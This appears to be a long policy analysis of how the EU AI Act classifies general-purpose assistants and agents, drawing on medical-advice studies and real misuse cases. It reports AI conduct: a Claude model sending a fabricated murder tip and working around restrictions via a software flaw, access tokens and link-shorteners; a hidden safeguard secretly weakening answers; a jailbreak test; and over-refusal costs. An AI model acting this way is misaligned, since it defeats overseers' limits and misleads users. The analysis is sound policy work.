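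General-purpose agents are harder to classify because a high-risk use may arise without anyone choosing it. Suppose a manager tells an agent, which its provider advertised for office work, to clear a crowded inbox. The agent finds forty job applications, ranks them, drafts polite rejections to thirty and puts the other ten at the top of the inbox. The Commission's rule on linked actions requires an intended high-risk purpose, which is hard to find here in either the manager's instruction or the agent's design.

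The classification would then depend on paragraph 12. If the provider sells the agent for any task and excludes nothing, its purpose includes recruitment and it is high-risk from the start. If the provider has consistently excluded recruitment, that use doesn't make the agent high-risk, and the ranking would have to count as foreseeable misuse. But Article 3(13) describes misuse that results from human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. A manager's vague instruction might qualify as foreseeable human behaviour. The definition less clearly covers an agent's own choice of an excluded method for a permitted task. A written exclusion addressed to customers doesn't prevent that choice unless the provider also builds the exclusion into the agent.

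## Whether a general model can be held to low-risk uses

A provider whose written terms exclude medical advice could support that exclusion by instructing the model to refuse such requests, adding warnings to its answers, or designing the product so that the model never makes the medical decision. Researchers have tested such instructions and counted warnings, and the FDA has cleared an insulin product that is reportedly designed to keep the medical decision away from the model.

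### Instructing the model

Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter ran the most direct test in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025), the journal version of their 2024 study. They told OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3 to act as a decision support tool in a doctor's office. They explained in the instructions that the tool had no FDA authorisation because it didn't count as a device, so it had to follow two rules from the FDA's criteria for decision support. It could only give information that supported a health professional, and its advice could not replace or direct that professional's judgment. A specific diagnosis or treatment would break the rules, especially in an emergency.

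In each chat, the researchers then made three requests. They asked first for advice on preventive care for a hypothetical patient, then for help with an emergency (cardiac arrest, sepsis, a severe allergic reaction, a stroke or an opioid overdose). Last, they tried a simple jailbreak, a message meant to get a model to break its rules, in which the user pleaded that they were "just an intern" and didn't know what to do. They ran each of the five scenarios five times, which gave 25 answers per model to each request. They also repeated everything after adding 48 examples of device and non-device software from the FDA's guidance to the instructions.

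| Request | GPT-4: device-like answers | Llama-3: device-like answers |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care (final answers) | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| Emergency, with the 48 examples | 100% | 52% |
| Intern's plea | 80% | 36% |
| Intern's plea, with the 48 examples | 68% | 76% |

The preventive care result may slightly overstate how well the instructions worked. Without the examples, four of Llama-3's answers began with device-like advice, which then disappeared and was replaced by an apology that it couldn't help. This suggests that a separate filter was checking the text as it appeared. If so, the instructions failed in those four cases and the filter removed the advice.

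In emergencies, the instructions had very little effect. The 48 examples did not change the overall rates of device-like advice. A plain request was enough to get such advice without a jailbreak, and GPT-4 gave less of it after the intern's plea than after the plain request.

In some of these failures, the model gave better advice than the rules allowed. GPT-4 recommended naloxone for the opioid overdose and epinephrine for the allergic reaction, which a bystander should give if they have them. Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, but that is hard to accept because, in their own selection of answers, Llama-3 recommends aspirin for the allergic reaction, the stroke and the overdose. Aspirin doesn't treat an allergic reaction or an opioid overdose, and it can make a stroke worse if the cause is bleeding.

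The percentages are also rough. Even if the 25 answers were independent, 52% would be compatible with a true rate from about 34% to 70%, and five repeats of one scenario are not fully independent. The researchers tested only two models, didn't vary the wording of the instructions, and judged the answers against non-binding guidance.

More importantly, the models date from 2024. Current models may follow such instructions much better, so the study is a poor guide to how often they would break these rules. But with 10,000 insulin questions a week, as in the earlier example, ten people a week would get an answer the provider has excluded even if the model failed only once in a thousand times.

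### Counting the warnings

Newer studies of disclaimers seem to contradict each other. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked each of 500 medical questions three times to models released between 2022 and 2025. They based the questions on common internet searches about symptoms, emergencies, medication, mental health and test results. They counted a disclaimer only if it covered the model's own limits, such as not being qualified to give medical advice.

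By this measure, disclaimers have nearly disappeared. They appeared in 26.3% of answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only 2022 model, in 12.4% from the 2023 models, in 7.5% from the 2024 models and in 0.97% from the four 2025 models. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, both from 2025, gave none. The 2025 rate is low regardless of GPT-3.5 Turbo's result, though the size of the fall depends heavily on it.

The warnings also weren't concentrated where mistakes are most dangerous. Across all the models, 12.6% of answers about mental health had a disclaimer, compared with 4.8% of answers about emergencies and 2.5% of answers about medication safety, the category closest to the insulin question. The models did better with medical images, adding disclaimers more often to the worrying ones. Sharma and colleagues report a fall to 1.05% for images too, but this doesn't fit their results for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which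 added disclaimers to 27% of mammograms and 69% of chest X-rays.

For *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (2026), Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues sent 227 questions from real patients to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3 in July 2025. They found that 97% of the 908 answers advised seeing a medical professional, and that the advice was more urgent for more urgent cases.

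The gap arises mainly because Sharma and colleagues deliberately didn't count advice to see a doctor, while Reis and colleagues did. Reis and colleagues also kept only questions from people with undiagnosed symptoms who hadn't yet seen anyone about them, and a referral is a natural answer to many of these. Both results can therefore be right. By mid-2025, chatbots had mostly stopped pointing out that they weren't doctors but still told people to see one.

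A smaller study of back pain, *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, covers later models. It found disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to written questions, including every answer from ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. When the questions involved images, the figure fell to 28% overall and to zero for those two models. The study used only five image questions, but someone who uploads a scan may well get less warning than someone who describes their pain in words.

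Warnings can also change without notice. *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy*, which tested four chatbots by requesting homeopathic remedies, found that refusals depended more on the chatbot and the date than on the health complaint. The researchers attribute this variation to updates. They also often got around the refusals. A regulator that accepted a chatbot's warnings as a safeguard might find them gone a month later.

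Reis and colleagues also graded each answer only by its strongest advice to see a professional. An answer that named a disease, suggested a dose and then recommended a doctor could therefore get the top grade. The FDA has noted that recommending a doctor may not make such an answer less directive.

### Keeping the model away from the dose

UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes, tells patients how much insulin to take. The FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025 as a Class II device, on the grounds that it was substantially equivalent to an older dose calculator called d-Nav. The FDA's clearance letter and summary describe how it works:

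1. A clinician prescribes the app and enters a treatment plan, including the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose target and the rule for adjusting the dose.
2. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, insulin taken and symptoms, by filling in fields, chatting or speaking. A connected glucose meter can also send readings.
3. The software calculates the next dose solely from the clinician's plan. Unless the clinician decides otherwise, a dose can't change by more than 20% at a time.
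4. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

These documents don't mention a language model, only a "Conversation Service" that is separate from the "Clinical Service". The company first claimed to use one in its announcement of the clearance on 25 June 2026, according to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026). The law firm Steptoe explains that a fixed algorithm sets the doses while the language model handles the conversation. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, reports that UpDoc's original 2024 concept used several general models, including GPT-4.

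This probably explains why the Congressional Research Service knew of no generative device in mid-2026, because for six months almost nobody outside the company and the FDA had reason to think UpDoc was one. It may also explain why a US health department spokesperson still said in September that the FDA hadn't authorised any. The FDA reviewed a dose calculator that patients can talk to, and may not regard the conversation as the medical function.

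If Steptoe is right, UpDoc holds a general model to a low-risk job, even though the product as a whole is one of the riskiest uses in the four-use example. The model records what the patient reports and passes on the result. It doesn't need to follow a rule against choosing doses, because the calculation wouldn't use any dose it made up.

The model can still cause harm by getting the inputs wrong. If a patient says "one fifteen" and the app records a glucose reading of 150, the calculator will work correctly but from the wrong number. The 20% limit prevents some of the harm, since a patient on 20 units could go no higher than 24 in one step. Missing a symptom could be worse, because if the patient mentions feeling shaky and the model doesn't record it, the lock won't come on. The model might also misstate the dose it has been given, unless the app shows the calculator's figure directly.

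UpDoc's makers tested the software, its cybersecurity and how people use it, but did no clinical testing for the clearance. However, according to IntuitionLabs, the founders had earlier led a randomised trial at Stanford of a voice assistant for adjusting basal insulin, published in 2023.

The design works because the task is narrow. It involves one disease and one kind of drug, and a clinician has written down the correct response to each situation. The FDA approved some future updates in advance, such as support for more types of insulin, if they stay within the cleared use. Nobody could write a plan like this for a general assistant, and UpDoc could not help the person with the blood test.

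### Conversations that become riskier

Suppose that person asks a general assistant what ferritin is, and the assistant explains that ferritin reflects the body's iron stores. The person says their own result was low, adds that they have been tired for weeks, and finally asks, "Should I take two a day?" The conversation has moved from explanation to treatment, although nobody chose a new use for the product and its provider's declared purpose stayed the same.

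The model's answers depend on the whole conversation, so the last answer can be far more specific than the first. A filter that checked only the latest message might find nothing medical in it. Checking the whole conversation would work better, but the filter would need a cutoff for when an explanation becomes advice. Participants in the UK regulator's workshop couldn't find an exact line of this kind for note-taking software.

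The large disclaimer studies can't measure this drift because each question was sent separately. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their standardised questions may not reflect real conversations, and suggest studying whether a model gives fewer warnings once it remembers what a user has told it. Weissman and colleagues came slightly closer to measuring drift, since each of their chats moved from preventive care to an emergency. Both models' final answers about preventive care followed the rules, but GPT-4 broke them every time in the emergency. That change of subject was abrupt, and a gradual one might be harder to catch. The FDA's proposed benchmark for staying in scope would need to include long conversations to be of much use in measuring drift.

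### Agents on real websites

An agent's task can become riskier even if the user adds nothing to it. On 18 July 2026, during a test at Anthropic, the company's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a made-up tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to think up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and one of the pages was about the murder and had a form for tips.

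The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, but there was no description on the page. The tip was marked as spam in the website's records and never reached the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. They called the delay unacceptable.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the test's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive. They didn't prohibit submitting forms. A false tip is arguably destructive, but whoever wrote the instructions evidently didn't anticipate one about a homicide. Banning all form submissions would have prevented the tip, but it would also have blocked harmless tasks that required submitting a form.

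The tip was one of several incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026. In others, Claude did face a restriction and got past it. It ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get round the limits of its web-fetching tool. Fortune reports that Anthropic attributes most of the incidents to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given.

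A provider can fix a gap in a list, such as the missing rule about forms, by adding a line. But if a model treats a restriction as an obstacle to the task, a longer list may just give it more restrictions to work around.

The incidents took place in tests and internal use, not in customers' products, and Anthropic says they had minimal real-world impact. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic didn't disclose how many incidents it found, how many transcripts it reviewed or what share of test runs were affected. The incidents are therefore good evidence that instructions and restrictions can fail in this way, but they don't show how often this happens.

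Anthropic is changing its model training to make such behaviour less likely. It has also turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works. Rijo reports that the new tools blocked every case Anthropic described, although catching known cases is easier than catching new ones.

Turning off the internet resembles UpDoc's design because neither limit depends on the model's cooperation. A provider could similarly let an office agent read web pages but require a person to approve anything it sends. This would slow the agent down, and people who approve dozens of requests a day may stop reading them, but someone would have had a chance to notice that the agent was about to contact the police.

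### The cost of refusing too much

Providers can also put filters on a general assistant. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 openly redirected some requests about cybersecurity and biology to a less powerful model. A provider could similarly pass insulin questions to a dedicated dose calculator, or refuse to answer them.

The difficulty is that dangerous questions are rare, so even a good filter would mostly stop harmless ones. In the earlier example, 10,000 of an app's ten million weekly conversations were about insulin doses. Suppose the filter catches 95% of these and wrongly stops 1% of everything else:

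- insulin questions caught: 0.95 × 10,000 = 9,500
- insulin questions missed: 500
- harmless conversations stopped: 0.01 × 9,990,000 = 99,900

About 91% of the conversations the filter stopped would be harmless. To get that share below 10%, the provider would have to cut the false alarm rate to about one in ten thousand. People asking about blood tests would see many false alarms, because their questions look most like the ones the filter is meant to stop, while few people writing a toast would ever see one.

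Anthropic faced a version of this trade-off with Fable 5, which also had a restriction that made it give deliberately weaker help without telling users. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and apologised after criticism. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, it said that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making one robust takes time, whereas it could target an invisible one more narrowly, with very few false positives. It now considers the invisible safeguard the wrong choice. Hidden limits are even more objectionable for medical questions, because someone who gets a deliberately vague answer about insulin doesn't know to ask elsewhere.

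Refusals and automatic referrals are also harder on some people than others. Reis and colleagues cite a survey in which people without regular access to primary care were particularly likely to ask chatbots for medical advice, and "see your doctor" is least useful to them. In their own study, three of the four models mostly told people outright to see a professional, even when the raters thought online advice was enough as a first step. Some of those people would pay for an appointment they didn't need, and others might learn to ignore the advice even when it mattered.

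Whether refusing is safer than answering depends on what people do after a refusal. In the earlier four-use example, a wrong insulin answer caused 10,000 units of harm and the app was wrong 5% of the time, so the expected harm of answering was 500 units. If nine in ten people who are refused find reliable advice elsewhere, the rest guess, and half of those guesses are as harmful as a wrong answer from the app, then the expected harm of refusing is also 0.1 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 500 units. If the app's error rate fell to 0.5%, refusing would do ten times as much harm as answering.

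These numbers are invented, and nobody should base a dosing policy on them, but they show why a refusal can't count as harmless just because the provider is no longer involved. Refusing makes most sense when the user has time and a better source of help, such as a patient who can reach their diabetes clinic by phone. It makes least sense in an emergency like the opioid overdose, where a bystander may have naloxone in hand and only minutes to use it.

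## Ordinary assistants used for critical work

The invented example of four uses assumed that 8% of a chat app's conversations were about blood tests and 0.1% about insulin doses. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) measured the share for health questions as a whole in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, and it is close to the first figure. They paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories, which gave them 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026. Health made up 5.4% of conversations in Pakistan, 6.7% in Nigeria, 7.1% in India and 11.6% in Brazil.

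Many of these conversations weren't critical. General health information was the largest category in every country, and some people wanted fitness coaching. Questions about symptoms or managing a condition made up roughly a third of the health conversations, or about 2.5% of all conversations. At that rate, an app with ten million conversations a week would get about 250,000 such questions.

Providers have published analyses of much larger samples. In 2025, OpenAI and the Harvard economist David Deming analysed 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations, when the product had 700 million weekly users. Costa-Gomes and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, examined more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. Roughly one in five involved the person's own symptoms or conditions, and people often asked outside clinic hours.

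Estimates of how much ChatGPT use is for work vary widely. OpenAI's study put the share at 27% worldwide, but *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a companion study of the four-country donors, found 18.5% in India. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found 61.1% in 37,845 Australian conversations from WildChat, a public research collection, and reports a worldwide figure of 37.3% from newer OpenAI data. Australians may use ChatGPT for work more than others do, but differences in whose conversations were sampled probably explain more of the gap.

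The four-country study found that drafting CVs, applying for jobs and preparing for interviews were among the most common work tasks. People mostly do these tasks for their own applications, so the finding doesn't show how often managers use ChatGPT for the high-risk task of ranking other people's applications.

### What usage data leave out

Providers can see far more conversations than outside researchers, but Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that providers publish only aggregate results, without users' demographics. The Copilot researchers left evaluating the safety of the answers for future work. OpenAI's study covers consumer use, so it can't show how staff use assistants that their employers buy.

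A bigger problem for anyone interested in risk tiers is that these studies mostly sort conversations by topic or task. OpenAI's study, for example, put health in the same category as fitness, beauty and self-care. Legal and official work is even harder to find, because much of it looks like ordinary writing. A request for ChatGPT to turn bullet points into paragraphs counts as writing whether the paragraphs are for a club newsletter or a court deciding whether a child can live at home.

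Chat records also end with the conversation, so they don't show whether someone who asked about a dose went on to take it, checked with a pharmacist or was only curious.

### People asking about their own health

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had a Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, rate the safety of ChatGPT's health answers from 1 to 7, and counted a conversation as high-risk if its worst answer scored 3 or less. By this measure, the share of health conversations that were high-risk ranged from 20.6% in Nigeria to 26.3% in Pakistan. The rate was 33% to 48% for questions about symptoms and conditions, compared with 8% to 12% for general health information. Typical failures included unsafe advice on medication or doses and not referring people to a professional.

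They then repeated the ratings after giving Gemini a profile of each user, built from what that person had told ChatGPT earlier. The high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. About one in four conversations that had looked safe turned out to be unsafe for the person asking. Advice to fast, for example, is usually harmless for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone with an eating disorder.

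Fitness conversations changed the most, from among the safest when Gemini had no information about the user to among the riskiest when it had some. This complicates schemes that classify a product by its function, because the FDA's wellness policy treats functions such as encouraging exercise as low-risk.

These figures aren't rates of harm, because nobody checked whether any user was hurt. The rater was also a language model rather than a clinician, though one of the researchers read 128 of the high-risk conversations and found a specific failure in each, which suggests few false alarms. The donors were paid volunteers from a crowdsourcing site and aren't representative of their countries.

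Scoring a conversation by its worst answer also makes long conversations look riskier. If each answer had an independent 3% chance of a low score, a conversation with one answer would have a 3% chance of being high-risk, and a conversation with ten answers would have a 26% chance. If people had longer conversations with newer models, this might partly explain the surprising rise in the high-risk rate with each model generation from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. People may also have trusted the newer models with harder questions. The rate fell in India and Nigeria with GPT-5.2, the newest model in the data.

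Tests with invented patients avoid some of these problems because researchers know the right answer in advance. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite a 2026 test in which ChatGPT Health recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 52% of emergency cases. But clinicians wrote those cases, so the result doesn't show how often real users describe an emergency.

### A report to a children's court

When professionals use an assistant for critical work, other people may read the result, and official inquiries sometimes follow. The most thorough inquiry concerns a child protection worker in Victoria, Australia, who used ChatGPT in 2023 to help write a report for the Children's Court, which had to decide whether a young child needed protection. The parents were facing charges over sexual offences, though not against the child.

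*Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), by Victoria's information commissioner (OVIC), describes the worst error in the worker's report. The worker's report stated that the father had used a doll for sexual purposes, but later listed the same doll among the parents' strengths because they had provided "age-appropriate toys".

The worker's manager approved the report. About a week after it went to the court, on the day of another hearing, one of the department's lawyers noticed the strange language and the inadequate risk assessment. The department withdrew the report and submitted a new one. OVIC found that the errors had not changed any decision about the child, so this was a near miss.

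The worker admitted using ChatGPT to save time and to turn bullet points into full paragraphs, but denied entering personal information. OVIC concluded that the worker probably had entered it, including names. Neither OVIC nor the department could check, because an employer's logs record visits to the ChatGPT website but not what people type there.

The department also reviewed a year of cases from the worker's unit and found signs of ChatGPT use in 100 of them. Across the department, nearly 900 employees, almost 13% of the workforce, visited the ChatGPT site in the second half of 2023. A visit doesn't show that an employee used ChatGPT for a court report, and the signs found in the cases were mostly stylistic, such as American spelling and overly sophisticated phrasing. Such signs are probably less useful now, because models write better and users can easily ask them for Australian spelling.

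### A football match that never took place

In October 2025, West Midlands Police in England were preparing for a match in Birmingham between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. They gave the local Safety Advisory Group, which advises the city council on event safety, a report on the risks. The report described a 2023 match between Maccabi and West Ham that Microsoft's Copilot had invented. Gizmodo reported that West Ham played the Greek team Olympiacos on the day of the supposed match, and that Microsoft could not reproduce the error.

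On 16 October, the panel advised banning Maccabi's fans. The police submitted the report with the invented match for another meeting on 24 October, according to the chief inspector of constabulary's letter to the government, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026). The match therefore can't have caused the original decision, though the report may have helped to keep the ban in place. OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, nonetheless more or less blames the invented match for the ban.

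Other AI-derived claims reached the panel earlier. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by British MPs, covers a letter that a police commander sent to the panel's chair on 10 October. Some of the letter's questionable information about disorder at Maccabi's 2024 match in Amsterdam came from an AI search. The letter claimed, among other things, that people "were thrown into the river". Dutch police told Cooke's inspectors that one person, a Maccabi supporter, had gone into a canal. The British police didn't repeat the letter's errors in their briefing on 16 October, but Cooke thought they would have been in the commanders' minds.

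Some of the false claims did not come from AI. The report of 24 October put the number of Dutch officers deployed at 5,000, but the number was about 2,000 in the force's own records and 1,200 according to the Dutch commanders. Craig Guildford, the chief constable at the time, later called the figure of 5,000 a "professional assumption". Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had affected the force's assessment of Maccabi's fans. Copilot therefore gave false information to people already inclined to believe it, and it's hard to say how much difference that information made.

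Copilot's role came to light only through outside scrutiny. Guildford told MPs in December that the West Ham match came from "social media scraping", and in January that it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. He corrected this six days later. The MPs accepted that nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence, and they later saw evidence that its use was unauthorised. In August 2026, the police watchdog IOPC announced an investigation into the conduct of five people. One is a staff member who allegedly got inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The investigation may not lead to disciplinary proceedings.

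Someone who truthfully reports using only a Google search may still have used AI. Solicitors Journal's *AI under the radar* points out that Google puts AI-generated summaries in its search results and that Microsoft has built Copilot into its Edge browser. Staff can therefore use AI without knowing it, and their organisation could become a deployer under the AI Act without anyone having decided to deploy AI.

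### Use-of-force reports

A federal judge in Chicago found a similar practice in body-camera footage. An immigration agent gave ChatGPT several images and a short description of an encounter, and asked it to write the narrative for a use-of-force report. Fox 32 Chicago's *Judge's 200-page report reveals new details on federal immigration crackdown in Chicago* identifies the agent's employer as Customs and Border Protection.

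Judge Sara Ellis mentioned this in a two-sentence footnote to a 223-page opinion, according to Fortune (2025). She wrote that using ChatGPT in this way undermines the agents' credibility and "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports" compared with the footage, according to Above the Law. Ellis did not trace any particular error to ChatGPT, and the footage is evidence that at least one agent did this, but not of how many did. Minnesota Lawyer (2025) adds that agencies lack clear policies on AI in such reports.

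This use would be a problem even if ChatGPT rarely made mistakes. A use-of-force report is supposed to be the agent's own account of what they saw and why they acted. ChatGPT had only a sentence or so and some pictures, so any other detail in the narrative was a guess. Even if the guesses were right, the report would be poor evidence of what the agent was thinking.

### Whisper in hospitals

The case of Whisper, OpenAI's speech transcription model, is different because the company had warned against this kind of use. *Whisper*, OpenAI's public description of the model, recommends against using it in high-risk domains such as decision-making. It also acknowledges that the model may add text that nobody spoke, and that OpenAI can't restrict people to the intended uses after release. The model's standard open-source licence allows almost any use.

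Hospitals used Whisper anyway, through products built on it. Burke and Schellmann (2024) reported for the Associated Press, in *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*, that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using Nabla's Whisper-based tool. Nabla had adapted the model to medical language and estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million medical visits.

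Estimates of how often Whisper invents text differ widely. One developer told Burke and Schellmann that he had found inventions in nearly every one of 26,000 transcripts. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), the study behind the Associated Press figures, found 187 inventions in more than 13,000 short, clear recordings, or about 1.4%. Nearly 40% of those inventions were harmful or concerning, for example because they could misrepresent the speaker. In one recording, Whisper made up a drug called "hyperactivated antibiotics".

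Both figures could be right, because a long transcript has more places for an error. If a consultation is as long as 40 of the short recordings, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one invented passage is 1 − 0.986^40, or about 43%. Background noise could raise this chance, and Nabla's adaptation of the model may have lowered it, so none of these numbers is a good estimate for the hospitals.

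Burke and Schellmann did not identify any patient harmed by an invented sentence. They note that such harm is hard to find because consultations are confidential. Nabla also deleted the recordings, citing data safety, so nobody could compare a transcript with what the patient had said. Clinicians had to edit and approve each note, and Nabla told Healthcare IT News (*OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say*) that it detects errors from those edits and from clinicians' feedback. This method misses errors that clinicians don't notice, such as an invented symptom that sounds plausible to a tired doctor.

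### Which tier these uses would be in

These professional cases can help check whether such work would count as critical under the AI Act's tiers. They don't test the Act itself, because none happened in the EU, where its high-risk duties don't apply yet. The table assumes that a company had openly sold a product for each use. Its tiers are based on a reading of the Act's text, not on rulings.

| Actual use | AI Act tier if sold for that use | Rules or checks in the real case |
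|---|---|---|
| Writing a child protection report | Probably not high-risk: Annex III has no entry for child protection, and its entry on courts covers help for judges | State privacy principles |
| Researching football fans for the police | High-risk if it assesses the past criminal behaviour of groups; probably not if it only looks up facts | Police conduct rules |
| Writing use-of-force reports | Probably not high-risk: Annex III covers evaluating evidence for the police, not writing it | A court's assessment of credibility |
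| Transcribing consultations | High-risk only if it is a medical device that needs third-party assessment | Privacy law, and the maker's non-binding warning |
| Answering questions about symptoms | High-risk if it is a medical device that needs third-party assessment | Device law, if the provider intends a medical use |

The Act would probably treat much of this as clerical work, even if the providers had been fully open about it. Its exceptions for listed systems take the same approach, covering improvements to finished text and preparatory work. The Victorian case shows the weakness of this approach. ChatGPT was used to improve some wording, but it turned a sign of danger to the child into a sign of good parenting, and a manager approved the result.

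Legislators could add more kinds of official writing to Annex III, but this would also cover a lot of harmless drafting. It would do little about a caseworker who uses an ordinary chatbot, because the provider hasn't sold it for child protection.

### What counts as misuse

The three public-sector cases may not be misuse in the AI Act's sense, because general assistants are meant for things like writing text and looking up facts. Unless the provider had excluded official reports, the caseworker was using ChatGPT as intended. These professionals erred by handing over work that required their own judgment, or by not checking the output. Their employers' rules were not always clear either. The Victorian department had no rules specific to generative AI at the time, whereas the use of Copilot in the West Midlands was unauthorised.

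A person who asks ChatGPT about a symptom isn't misusing it in either sense. They have no professional duty to check the answer and often can't. Hospitals that used Whisper-based tools are a less clear case, since OpenAI had advised against high-risk uses but released the model on terms that allowed them. Doctors could at least check the notes. The false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police fits none of these descriptions, because no person chose that use.

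These distinctions affect who should act. An employer can train a caseworker or block a website, but a patient at home depends on the provider. With Whisper, the company that built the medical product was best placed to test it on real consultations, and OpenAI's documentation recommends testing the model in its intended setting before deployment.

### Benefits from the same kind of use

AI scribes, tools that record a consultation and draft the doctor's note, also have some of the best evidence of benefit. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 238 outpatient doctors in 14 specialties. For two months, a third of them had access to Nabla, a third to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, and the rest worked as usual. Doctors with Nabla spent 9.5% less time on each note than the control group. DAX made no significant difference to time. Doctors' survey answers suggested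 less burnout and a lighter workload with either tool. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* describes a second randomised trial, in Wisconsin, that also found less burnout and less time on notes.

The first trial may not have tested Whisper, because a copy of its registration on the website Syfrah describes Nabla's speech recognition as proprietary. The doctors used the scribes in only about 30% of visits. They also knew which group they were in, which could have influenced their answers about burnout. Any benefit to patients would be indirect, for example if a less exhausted doctor listens better.

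Doctors reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally". The most common were omissions and wrong pronouns, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. There was one mild adverse event. These reports have the same limitation as Nabla's monitoring, because doctors can report only the errors they notice.

Still, the trial is a reason not to judge note-taking tools by their worst failures. Tired doctors make mistakes in notes too, and a tool that occasionally invents a phrase could be safer overall if it also records things they would have forgotten. The same may be true of other official writing, but the result doesn't automatically apply there, because the conditions can differ. A health system chose these scribes, connected them to its records and expected doctors to review the notes, whereas the Victorian caseworker used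 a chatbot that the department hadn't set up and couldn't monitor.

### From cases to rates

Each of the three public-sector cases became known because someone had a particular reason to look closely. A lawyer was preparing for a hearing, a judge was comparing reports with video, and MPs were examining a controversial ban. Most official documents never get this attention, so while the known cases show that such failures happen, there could be ten similar ones or ten thousand. Nobody knows how many reports of the same kind were accurate either, so the cases can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

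A trial has the opposite problem. It has a known number of visits, but usually too few to detect rare and severe harm. In the scribe trial, doctors used the tools in about 15,250 visits and reported no serious adverse event. A standard rule of thumb is that if an event doesn't occur in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence:

3 / 15,250 ≈ 0.02%, or about 1 in 5,000 visits

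At this rate, the 7 million visits that Nabla had estimated by 2024 would include nearly 1,400 serious events. The true number may well be far lower, even zero, but the trial can't rule out 1,400. The calculation also assumes that doctors noticed every such event and linked it to the scribe.

Researchers could get a better estimate of the errors by comparing the notes from a random sample of consultations with the recordings. They would need patients' permission, and the recordings would have to be kept long enough to check.

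## What organisations that deploy a model must do

The usual argument for putting duties on deployers is that they know what they use the system for, whom the results affect and which checks come between an output and a decision, while a provider that sells the same assistant to 50,000 businesses mostly has to guess these things. A hospital, for example, is well placed to check an AI scribe's notes against recordings, because it has the patients, the doctors and the recordings.

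### How much deployers know

Deployers know best how a tool is used when they chose it for a particular task. A hospital that buys software to detect deteriorating patients knows which wards run it. An employer that gives all its staff a general assistant knows much less about how it is used, since one employee may be editing emails while another compares job candidates.

Deployers can also see how their tools work together. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital that links systems from four vendors. The first system estimates each patient's risk from surgery, and others use that estimate to suggest anaesthetic doses and set alarm thresholds on the ward. The first vendor then recalibrates its system on newer patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The alarm system's maker tested it with the old estimates, so it may now perform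 worse even though it hasn't changed. Only the hospital sees the whole chain, but the AI Act requires it to monitor each system on the basis of that system's own instructions, which may not mention the others.

A deployer can usually contact the people affected and hear their complaints, but it may not know whether the system treats them fairly. To compare results by ethnicity or disability, an employer, for example, needs data that EU privacy law mostly forbids it to process. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amendment to the AI Act, allows but does not require deployers to process such data in exceptional cases to find and correct bias. The processing must be strictly necessary, and deployers must apply the required safeguards.

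Deployers also decide who reviews a tool's output and whether to stop using the tool, but this control doesn't make the checks effective. A manager approved the Victorian child protection report without noticing the contradiction about the doll. Reviewers need to know how a tool tends to fail, and the provider is more likely than the deployer to have that information.

Relying on deployers can also waste effort. If 1,000 employers each spend 40 hours testing the same assistant for bias against older applicants, they spend 40,000 hours on work that the provider could largely have done once. It makes more sense for deployers to check what only they can see, such as whether their recruiters ever read the CVs that get low scores.

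### Duties under Article 26

Article 26 of the AI Act gives deployers mainly duties of this second kind. It covers only high-risk systems, so it doesn't apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must:

- take measures to ensure that it follows the provider's instructions
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
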